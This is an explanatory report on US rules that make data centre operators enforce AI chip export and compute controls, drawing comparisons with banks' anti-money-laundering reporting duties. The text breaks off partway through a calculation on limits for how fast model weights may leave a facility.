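# How data centre operators are made to enforce AI compute and export rules

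## AI data centres and the rules that apply to them

An AI data centre is a building that houses the processors companies use to train and run AI models, along with the network, cooling and power supply those processors need. The US government restricts who may buy and use the most powerful of these processors, here called AI chips. Since October 2024 it has made operators, the companies that run data centres and control the chips inside, responsible for a growing share of the enforcement. An operator may have to find out who its customers are, keep logs, vet its staff, account for every chip and report to a regulator. Most of these duties come from export law, which lawmakers designed for goods that cross borders. Much of the argument over the newest rules arises because export law is poorly suited to rented computing.

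### Inside the building

NVIDIA's H100 is still a useful reference point, although it is several years old and slower than its successors. NVIDIA specifies 80 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of up to 700 watts for the version used in large servers, which hold four or eight chips each. The chips in a server exchange data over a dedicated link, NVLink, at 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times the rate of an ordinary PCIe connection. Another network, InfiniBand in NVIDIA's own designs, connects the servers. Ten thousand H100s can draw 7 megawatts, excluding cooling and the servers' other components.

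Large training runs need this kind of building because no single chip has enough memory for them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by processing vast amounts of data. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, more than four H100s can hold, and training needs several times that space for intermediate results. The developer therefore splits the model and the data across many chips. These chips have to exchange results at every step, and over a slow connection they would spend most of their time waiting.

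Running a finished model requires less coordination between chips than training one. Each answer needs only enough chips to hold the model, and an operator can spread requests over several sites. The volume of requests fills data centres, since a service with millions of users needs thousands of chips working at once.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the data centres behind advanced models each hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It adds that many developers rent because of the upfront cost. The rules' term for such renting is "remote access", which means that a customer uses chips in someone else's data centre over a network without receiving the hardware.

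### The companies involved

Up to six companies can be involved in supplying and using one rented chip. In a hypothetical case in Malaysia, a property company owns the building and leases out halls with power and cooling. An investment fund owns the chips, and an operator runs the servers for the fund and decides who can log in. A cloud reseller rents a thousand chips from the operator on a long contract and rents them out by the hour. A young company in Singapore signs the rental contract with the reseller and pays the bill. The end user is that company's parent in Shenzhen, whose engineers train a model on the chips.

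Each of these companies knows who it deals with directly, and often little more. The landlord can see how much electricity is used. The operator can also see how hard the chips are working, but its contract is with the reseller, and its logs may not show that the end user is in Shenzhen.

One company often fills several of these roles. Although Meta runs its computing mostly for itself, Heim and colleagues count it as a compute provider, so that a developer cannot escape a duty by labelling its own use internal. In export paperwork, "end user" instead means the company abroad that receives and uses an item, which for a chip is normally the operator. A form can therefore truthfully list the Malaysian operator as end user even when the computing goes to Shenzhen.

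### Measuring a chip

US rules sort chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula in the Federal Register (2025) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together, and if it works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

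For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure relies on sparsity, a technique that exploits zeros in a model's parameters and, NVIDIA explains, doubles the chip's speed. The rule counts only dense calculation, without the technique. A footnote to the NVIDIA datasheet gives the correction, which is to halve the number:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

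The advertised figure already includes the formula's factor of 2, so it is not multiplied by 2 again. The 16-bit figures give the same result (989.5 × 16). The 64-bit figures give only 4,288, but the chip's maker cannot use that lower value because the highest value counts.

The main threshold is 4,800 TPP, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The H100 has more than three times that. A small, dense chip also falls in the top category if it has at least 1,600 TPP and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon.

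TPP can also be summed across the chips in a data centre. The latest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s exceed that threshold, which is 95 full eight-chip servers. Newer NVIDIA chips exceed it in smaller numbers, with 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

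TPP does not account for memory, so the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, has the same TPP. It also measures a chip's peak performance rather than its use, so an unused chip has the same TPP as one that has been training a model for a month.

### How export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on exporting civilian goods that also have military uses. BIS can license a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. Whether a company needs a licence generally depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. BIS may then judge an application case by case or start from a presumption of denial, which makes approval unlikely.

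The regulations still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. An export sends the item out of the country, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to China. An in-country transfer changes who uses the item or what it is used for within one foreign country, and can break the law even if the item never crosses a border. According to Morrison Foerster, a European company paid $1.5 million in January 2026 to settle a case of this kind, after its Chinese subsidiary transferred chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List. The list is a US blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods. When controlled chips, or the use of them, reach a person or place the rules do not allow, this is usually called diversion.

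The strictest rules apply to the restricted countries, which are Macau and the countries in the EAR's Country Group D:5, the US arms-embargo list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Since October 2023, licence requirements have depended on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. A top-category chip needs a licence whether it is going to Shanghai or to the Singapore branch of a Chinese group.

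An end-use control requires a licence because of what someone will do with an item, even if the item could otherwise be exported freely to that country. It usually applies to a company that has "knowledge" of that use. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that the use will occur, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

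The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) binds foreign companies that trade in foreign-made goods mainly through the foreign direct product rule. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the rule covers an item made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if the item is the direct product of certain US technology, software or equipment. An AI chip can therefore go from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia and be subject to the US Export Administration Regulations throughout. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million over foreign-made sensors and car software that it had sold to Huawei, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. BIS can also cut a foreign company off from future supplies, which may be the bigger threat to an operator that depends on American chips.

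BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the seller ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The remote access rule regulates the service through the hardware. If a foreign data centre starts to provide large amounts of computing to companies from restricted countries, the change of use can count as a transfer of the chips, even though nobody has moved them, and the operator then needs a licence. BIS also maintains that its older rules already covered some of this renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this claim as contestable.

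The rules leave a large gap for data centres inside the United States. Chips in a Virginia data centre have never left the country, so they have not been exported. They have not undergone an in-country transfer either, because the EAR define that as a change within a foreign country. The *National Law Review* article concludes that the remote access rule, as written, does not cover computing that a Chinese company rents from a facility in the United States.

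### Export rules and compute rules

Export rules govern who may have or use chips, while compute rules govern what a developer may train above a certain size and what notice it must give a government. The two are easy to confuse because they can apply to the same operator and both involve counting computation.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also sought to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked this policy in January 2025, as he noted in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so these duties no longer apply. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly requires developers to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose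 model passes 10^25 operations.

These thresholds are totals, while TPP is based on a rate. Suppose a company rents 758 H100s, just enough to exceed the limit in the remote access rule. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, it would need about five months to reach 10^25 operations and more than four years to reach 10^26. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so it would take longer. Such a company could trigger the export rule without training a model big enough for Biden's reporting duty. An American developer with a hundred thousand chips in Texas could trigger the reporting duty but not the export rule.

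Some export rules depend on the kind of computing a customer does. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying AI chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese customers could be a red flag for military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The remote access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shops and social networks. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know something about what its customer is computing, not only the customer's name.

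### The rules in order

The newest American texts use "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones use "artificial intelligence". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies need not revise earlier regulations. So an "advanced SI semiconductor" in the remote access rule is an AI chip. In the industry, though, the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

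The main steps so far are these:

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put advanced chips, and items for supercomputers in China, under export control.
- October 2024: a programme that Export Compliance Daily (2024) covered at its launch let foreign data centres apply to become validated end users, companies that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment, on stated conditions.
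- January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips and a new control on the parameters of certain advanced models.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but left the older chip controls in place.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China, on security conditions.
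- November 2026: the remote access rule took effect on the 19th, requiring licences for chips in foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies from restricted countries, and formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule.

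## Why operators are asked to enforce the rules

BIS cannot audit a company in Shenzhen, and it has no staff inside most of the foreign data centres where American chips run. The operator has staff in the building and a contract with whoever rents the chips, and it can end the rental. A regulatory intermediary is a private company that the law requires to keep records on its customers, check them or turn them away. Airlines have this role when they keep passenger lists, check identities and refuse boarding, as do banks when they ask where a customer's money came from.

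Most accounts of regulation involve two parties, a government that makes a rule and a company that has to obey it. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third, the intermediary, whose work ranges from giving expert advice to monitoring the companies the rule targets. Operators only partly fit this role because they need the licence under the remote access rule, so they monitor the customer but can also break the rule themselves.

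### Four capacities and one customer

Heim and colleagues divide an operator's work into four capacities: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Larkspur, a young AI company, rents 20,000 H100s for ninety days and tells the operator it will use them to serve a finished chatbot to the public, but it trains a new model instead. At 40% of the chips' full 16-bit speed, the run will take about 6 × 10^25 operations. Local law, like the EU's, requires developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^25 operations, and Larkspur has not done so.

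Securing means the operator guards the building, keeps the chips' built-in software up to date and isolates Larkspur's servers from other customers'. These measures protect Larkspur's model from theft, and the operator would take them for an honest customer too. Heim and colleagues judge that good ordinary security stops most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly fails against state-backed hackers.

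For record keeping, the operator stores Larkspur's registered name, its bank details, the internet addresses its staff log in from, and a bill for 43.2 million chip-hours. Nobody has to look at these records at the time, but investigators can use them if something goes wrong later and they need to know who had the chips.

The operator checks Larkspur's story against its own measurements. It finds that the chips are busy at a constant rate and that the servers exchange a great deal of data with each other but send very little to the internet. A public chatbot would be exchanging data with its users all day. The later section on logging covers how far an operator can trust such inferences, but here they are at least grounds for asking Larkspur for an explanation, as a bank asks about an odd transfer.

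The operator enforces the rules by restricting Larkspur's access. It can slow the job, suspend it or close the account. It may do so on a tip from the police without having verified anything. It may also catch Larkspur in a false statement and insist that it send the missing notice, without restricting its access.

Reporting to the government is separate from all four. The operator could close Larkspur's account and tell no one, or file a report and leave the account open. Heim and colleagues propose that operators disclose most information only when an authority lawfully requests it, and report automatically only in cases such as very large training runs. American banks file millions of reports unprompted and also answer requests from investigators. According to the *Year in Review for FY 2025* from FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that collects bank reports, investigators sent 1,065 requests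 through the agency about 6,883 suspects to nearly 14,000 institutions, and got 64,259 positive responses.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for giving operators these jobs has five premises:

1. Frontier AI needs large amounts of computing.
2. A small number of operators hold most of that computing.
3. An operator can see enough to tell which customers matter.
4. An operator can cut a customer off.
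5. An operator will do so if the law makes it liable for failing to.

Frontier AI developers need, if anything, more computing than they did when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing faster than the world as a whole, and that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. But Heim and colleagues concede that better algorithms keep making it cheaper to train a powerful system. Operators who watch only their largest customers will therefore catch the first developer to build a capability, but may miss another that reproduces it cheaply two years later. Export rules also have to reach smaller users, because they restrict who may use the chips, whether or not those users are training a frontier model.

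Ownership figures appear to support the argument from concentration. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate misses some owners, and it converts every chip into H100s by its peak 8-bit speed, which is a rough guide to actual performance. The other 29% includes Chinese companies and the neoclouds, which are smaller operators, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, that mainly rent out AI chips. Ownership is also an imperfect guide to who operates or uses the chips, since the five companies rent some of what they use.

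This concentration helps a government track large training runs more than it helps enforce export controls. A government that wants to know about every training run with 20,000 chips has few operators to contact, but a banned customer needs only one willing operator, and a neocloud of modest size can supply 758 H100s, enough to exceed the threshold in the remote access rule. The share held by the five largest companies is almost no guide to how many small operators could supply that many.

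Training across several sites weakens another part of the 2024 argument. Heim and colleagues wrote that large training runs need chips in one place. That claim was already too strong, because Google had reported in December 2023 that it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Microsoft has since announced a dedicated network that joins a site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin for training. In both cases a single company runs all the sites, so it can still add up the total use. If a customer spreads a job over several operators, none of them can do this, because each sees only its own share.

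A developer could try to evade a compute threshold by splitting a training run among several operators. This resembles structuring in banking, where a customer splits a large sum into deposits small enough to escape a reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues think it would be hard to do with computing. They reason that if a government sets its threshold just above today's largest models, the next generation will need about ten times as much compute, so a developer would need more than ten operators to stay under the limit at each one. That is right for a run ten times the threshold, but three operators are enough for a run twice the threshold. Training one model with three rival companies would still be hard to coordinate, and moving data between them would slow the work.

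Banks have not eliminated structuring, which appeared as a category in 1.25 million of the suspicious activity reports that FinCEN received in the 2025 fiscal year. But they can legally share information through a channel with more than 7,200 registered institutions. Heim and colleagues propose a similar exchange among operators, and warn that sharing customer details between rivals may raise problems under competition law.

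An operator knows more about how much computing a customer bought than about who the customer is or what the job is for. It bills for the computing, and Heim and colleagues consider those records very hard for a customer to falsify. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has to estimate from outside what five leading developers use. The operator identifies a customer from documents and login data that a determined customer can fake, and in a chain like the Malaysian one described earlier, it may be able to identify only the reseller. It normally has no access to the customer's code or data, so it can only infer the purpose of the job from load and traffic.

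Cutting off a customer is the easy part of enforcement, since operators already close accounts for non-payment and abuse. Even when a customer rents bare servers and controls all the software on them, the operator controls the network, so it can disconnect them. The main advantage over controls on hardware alone is that an operator can end a rental the same day, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip it has already shipped. However, an operator that cannot see the customer's code cannot block one particular model and leave the rest of the account running. Closing the account also comes too late if the customer has already finished training its model and copied it elsewhere.

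That leaves liability, which banks have worked under for decades. Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks and perhaps licences for data centre operators, but they have no data on how operators respond to penalties.

### What happened when banks had to report

American banks must file a report on any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. They must also file a suspicious activity report on conduct that looks like money laundering or other crime. A bank that fails to report can be fined heavily. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) showed how heavy fines can make the reports worthless.

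His model starts from a mismatch. A bank knows a good deal about a transfer, but a short report tells the government little more than that the transfer is suspicious. The bank pays a fine if it stayed silent about a transfer that turns out to be laundering, and pays nothing for a needless report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one transfer in 100 is laundering and that the bank's check is right nine times in ten, for clean and dirty transfers alike. The chance that a transfer is laundering is then:

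if the check flags it: (0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 1 in 12

if it does not: (0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 1 in 892

When a bank reports only the transfers it flags, one in 12 of the reported cases is real. Reporting every transfer lowers that share to one in 100, the same rate investigators would face with no reports.

The size of the fine decides which of these happens. Say a report costs the bank $50 and the government uncovers one in ten of the laundering cases that the bank leaves unreported. The bank starts to report unflagged transfers as well once the expected fine on one of them exceeds $50:

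fine × 1/892 × 1/10 = $50, so fine = $446,000

If the fine is above $446,000, it is cheaper for the bank to report every transfer. Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that needless reports also cost the bank money.

His evidence from the United States is consistent with the model but does not prove it. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and about 45,000 between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions, however, peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, particularly after September 2001.

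An Italian study suggests otherwise. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared reporting by banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with reporting by banks they did not inspect, before and after the inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, including more high-quality ones, and the effect came mainly from inspections that led to some formal action. However, the data group together everything from a letter of reprimand to a fine, so the study offers some support for inspecting banks and following up, but little evidence about the very large penalties that worried Takáts.

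In the United States, FinCEN counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, plus 21.5 million cash reports. How useful the reports appear depends heavily on the measure used. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, found a filing linked to the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases they opened, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. The IRS (2026) also cites a 98% conviction rate in cases that used bank filings, but this is hard to interpret without the rate for cases that did not use them.

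The most hostile reading is Anthony's *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It sets the two numbers in its title against an estimated compliance cost of $59 billion a year. The figure of 275 is too low even on Anthony's own assumptions, because it matches only the IRS cases that started with a suspicious activity report, and counting every kind of filing gives about 308. It also leaves out the FBI and every other agency. Nobody can supply a proper total because, as ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) recounts, law enforcement agencies give FinCEN little data on how they use the reports or what comes of them.

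A fixed reporting threshold covers more transactions as prices rise. The Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions, set in 1972, would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had followed inflation. The adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of filings in every year since 2014. Over the decade to 2023, police and other agencies opened about 5.4% of the reports through FinCEN's portal. Computing thresholds could become outdated faster, since each new generation of chips puts smaller installations over a fixed TPP limit.

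In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge banks by their effectiveness. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked banks to "measure success by the volume of paperwork".

This only partly applies to operators. About 335,000 businesses file reports with FinCEN, but few operators can host a frontier training run, so a regulator could read everything they send. However, Takáts assumes that banks report honestly and earn nothing from the transaction. Larkspur's 43.2 million chip-hours, at an assumed $2 each, bring the operator $86 million. If a quarter of that is profit and the operator expects regulators to catch one such rental in ten, refusing Larkspur makes financial sense only if the fine exceeds about $216 million. An operator in that position has good reason to avoid questioning its best customer, even if it reports every doubtful small one.

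A fine large enough to make an operator report its best customer also leads operators to file even more needless reports. Regulators can instead inspect operators, which the Italian results favour, and BIS can also threaten to restrict their future supply of chips.

### When the operator and the developer are the same company

The argument assumes that someone other than the developer runs the data centre, but often the developer runs it itself. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25% of all AI computing sold since 2022, with about three quarters of Google's total running on chips it designs itself. Epoch AI notes that Google divides its computing between its AI laboratory DeepMind, other internal uses and outside customers, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in computing of their own.

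Suppose Larkspur does well and builds its own data centre. It would still secure its model, which it wants to protect as much as any regulator does. It would still keep records, since its engineers need them to share out the chips, but if it deleted them, no second company would have an invoice to produce. Larkspur would also be verifying its own claims, and to enforce the rules it would have to halt its own training run, on which it may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Without an intermediary, the government would again be regulating a single company that has every reason to slant its answers in its own favour.

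For this case, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and, eventually, rules that require some separation between the computing business and the AI business. A register of chip sales would also help, because the government could compare what the seller delivered with what the operator declares. That check is also harder for Google's own chips, because Google is the designer, operator and developer, so a regulator would have to get an independent count from the factory. Whistleblowing has a modest precedent in banking, where FinCEN has run a programme since 2021 and evaluated 198 new tips in the 2025 fiscal year.

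Close partnerships fall somewhere in between. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI's success, as Amazon has in Anthropic's, so such an operator loses more than rental income if it cuts off its customer.

Export rules handle a company that supplies its own computing better than safety rules do, at least when the company is openly Chinese. The licence requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered, so it applies at purchase, before any operator is involved. It fails if a Chinese group buys through a front company and then runs the data centre itself, because the operator is then the party the rule was meant to exclude. A later section covers this problem along with operators backed by a hostile state.

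### Privacy, small operators and flight

Anthony's objection to bank reporting is about privacy as much as waste. He argues that if most reports help only after the police suspect someone, the police could get a warrant and ask the bank. The same argument applies to operators, though it is a much stronger objection to automatic reporting than to keeping records. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a small number of companies with enormous bills, and that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. They also want operators to rely on measurements of load and traffic and not inspect code or data.

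That answer is fair for Larkspur but weaker for a foreign company that worries about the American government. European judges have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and a duty to report foreign customers to Washington would invite a similar legal challenge. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators could report to the customer's own government if it is an ally. That would not help Chinese customers, whom the export rules mostly concern.

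Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. In 2020 GAO examined the costs of complying with bank secrecy rules at eleven banks and found that identity checks accounted for 29% and reporting for another 28%. The burden fell more heavily on the smaller banks, according to regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). A neocloud has to write the same procedures as Microsoft but has far fewer customers to spread the cost over. Exempting small operators would solve this, but banned customers would then go to them. Shared software and standard forms, which Heim and colleagues also recommend, are a less tidy solution but avoid that problem.

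Customers may also leave for countries with laxer rules, so Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on international agreement. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards for fighting money laundering and whose members can put pressure on a country that ignores them. An equivalent for computing would give advanced chips only to countries that supervise their operators. This works as long as the participating countries make the best chips, and the threat is weaker against an operator that can fill its data centres with Chinese chips. Governments also agree about terrorist financing more readily than they agree about AI, and some would welcome the business that stricter countries lose.

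American export law already has some of the club's reach, because its rules still apply to a chip after it is exported. A customer that moves from an operator in Malaysia to one in Indonesia is still using hardware subject to American controls, and the new operator has the same duties as the old one. The customer could avoid the rules more easily by moving to a data centre in the United States, where the remote access rule does not apply.

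## Approval in return for security duties: the US data centre programme of 2024 to 2026

An export licence covers a shipment, but the data centre that receives the chips may run them for years and rent them to hundreds of customers. In October 2024 BIS began to let foreign data centre operators become validated end users if they passed a thorough check and accepted ongoing duties. Their suppliers could then ship to them without a licence for each order. BIS's launch announcement, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), explicitly presented this as an exchange in which operators commit to American security requirements and get predictable supplies.

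BIS already ran a general version of the programme for companies in China and India. It could revise, suspend or revoke an approval at any time, and in 2025 it revoked approvals through its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*.

### What an applicant had to submit

The new programme was open to data centres in any country to which exporting the chips required a licence, except countries under an arms embargo. In 2024 the eligible countries included most of the Middle East but not Malaysia, for which BIS did not yet require a licence.

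Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it, and disclose any dealings with organisations on half a dozen American blacklists. It had to describe the guards, access rules and network at each site, and submit plans for cybersecurity, logging, staff and incidents. It also had to submit a "technology control plan" that estimated how much computing each kind of use would need. Reviewers could use that estimate to question an operator that wanted, for example, 20,000 chips for a service that needed 3,000.

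A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each application. It considered whether the host government had given assurances about safe and secure use of the chips, so an operator's application depended partly on a promise it could not make itself. The operator also had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials. If the committee approved, BIS sent a letter with conditions for that case, such as a ban on supplying companies of concern with more than a set amount of computing.

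Each approval covered specific buildings. The operator could move chips to another of its approved sites in the same country, but needed separate permission to send them abroad. It also had to tell BIS promptly about any material change to the information it had submitted. Applying carried little risk, since a rejected operator could still receive chips under ordinary licences.

BIS expected ten applications. It estimated the paperwork at 29.4 minutes each by counting them with ordinary licence filings, but a full security plan must take far longer to prepare.

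### Universal and national status

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the licence requirement to the whole world, so many more operators had a reason to apply. It also split the status in two. Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allied countries could seek universal status, which covered their data centres across many countries. Companies from anywhere except the restricted countries could seek national status, which covered one country at a time. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the limits in numbers of advanced chips:

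| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Buyers in the 18 allied countries | None |
| Small orders elsewhere | About 1,700 chips without a licence |
| Unapproved companies elsewhere | 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with Washington |
| Company with national status | 320,000 chips over two years |
| Company with universal status | A share of the company's own total |

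Chips for approved companies did not count against the country's allocation, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Even in a country with the higher cap of 100,000 chips, one company with national status could therefore buy more than three times as much as all unapproved buyers combined. This gave companies a strong incentive to accept the conditions.

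National applicants faced more requirements. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, as amended in 2025, only they still had to provide a customer list. They also had to explain how they could check that the chips were still in the country, for example by timing how long the chips take to respond to nearby secure servers. They could get the status only if their government had an arrangement with the United States.

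BIS wanted the application to come from whoever owned the chips. In the Malaysian example from the first section, the owner is the investment fund, although it has no staff in the building and the operator decides who can log in. The fund would have had to name the other companies involved, and BIS could have asked each of them for written assurances.

### Owners, transfers and uses

The conditions for both kinds of status filled nineteen paragraphs of BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an annex to the EAR. BIS removed the programme on 19 November 2026, so no operator has to meet them today, but they are still a very detailed official list of what a government might ask of an operator. Later sections cover the paragraphs on usage logs, staff vetting, suppliers, shipping and disposal, and reports and audits.

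An approved company had to be free of ownership, control or influence from a restricted country. BIS took the test from the manual for American contractors that handle classified information, and added factors such as the company's finances, its enforcement record and counterintelligence concerns about its managers and owners. The company could have no ties to foreign military or military-intelligence users, and joint research counted as a tie. Its parents and subsidiaries had to pass as well, so a cloud company could fail because its parent's laboratory had a research agreement with a Chinese military institute. Approved companies, including foreign ones, had to follow the American limits on investing in Chinese technology.

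The company also had to report any stake that a restricted-country investor held in it, and any debt it owed to one. If its shares traded mainly on an exchange in the United States or an allied country, it could leave out investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $10 billion, the limit was therefore $1 million, or 0.01% of its shares. Public companies rarely know their shareholders in such detail. The duty to report Chinese stakes also implied that a company could have some, while the other ownership paragraph required it to have no Chinese ownership factors at all. BIS would have had to decide case by case when a passive 2% holding became influence.

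Without BIS's permission, an approved company could not transfer chips to a company from a restricted country, to anyone working for a blacklisted party, or to anyone employed by a restricted country's government. The restrictions on individuals were based on their employer rather than their citizenship, so a Chinese citizen working for a Norwegian company could receive chips unless there was a high risk that the person would help divert them.

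The conditions on renting out chips were looser. An approved company could not train the most advanced models for customers from outside the allied group, but BIS expressly allowed it to rent out chips for inference (running a finished model). For example, a Chinese travel company could have rented 1,000 H100s to run its chatbot. Under the remote access rule that replaced the programme, the same rental is over the threshold, so the operator would need a licence.

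An approved company also had to ensure that nobody used its chips to support the military or intelligence services of a restricted country, or for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. An operator cannot guarantee that outcome if it cannot see its customers' code, because a facial recognition job for a secret police force may look much like a job that sorts holiday photographs.

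### The location caps

Companies with universal status also had to limit where they put their chips. BIS added up the TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, and set three caps as shares of the total:

- no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside that group;
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

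Suppose an American cloud company owns 400,000 H100s, with a total of about 6.3 billion TPP. Its caps are:

outside the United States: 400,000 × 0.50 = 200,000 chips

outside the allied group: 400,000 × 0.25 = 100,000 chips

in Malaysia alone: 400,000 × 0.07 = 28,000 chips

The company can place 84,000 chips in three countries at the 7% cap, so it needs a fourth to use its full allowance of 100,000. If it uses the full allowance, it can put only another 100,000 in allied countries such as Germany and Japan. The White House's fact sheet gives only the 7% figure, which makes it look like a cap on a company's total chips abroad.

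Once the company reaches the cap, it has to add about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it adds in Malaysia (93 ÷ 7). The cap was set as a percentage so that the company could expand abroad only as fast as it expanded at home and in allied countries. Newer chips use up the cap faster because it is measured in TPP. With the same total, the company could have only about 12,300 B200s in Malaysia.

A company's share of chips in a country can also rise without it sending any more there. If the company scraps 100,000 old chips in Virginia, its total falls to 300,000 and its 28,000 Malaysian chips become 9.3% of that total. It is arguable whether this would have broken the rule, because BIS barred companies from transferring or installing chips above the cap, and this company has done neither.

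The caps covered only the chips a company owned. The American company could rent another 20,000 in Malaysia from a local owner, and those would count against the owner's allocation or the country's. Companies with universal status had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one, which gave BIS some warning of expansion abroad.

### Training and storing advanced models

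The AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. Weights are a model's parameters, and a closed model is one whose developer has not published them. An approved company could train such models only in the United States or an allied country. Elsewhere it could fine-tune them, meaning train a finished model further, if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training. For a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the limit was 5 × 10^25, five times the size at which the EU requires developers to report a training run.

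The company could store the weights in any allied country. It could also store them in other countries outside the restricted group, but only in a facility that met the security conditions and that a company from the allied group owned or ran. The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used, and the company had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to those devices. If the weights could leak within six months at a connection's normal rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

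Few commercial services would have escaped that last condition. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2 trillion bytes, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

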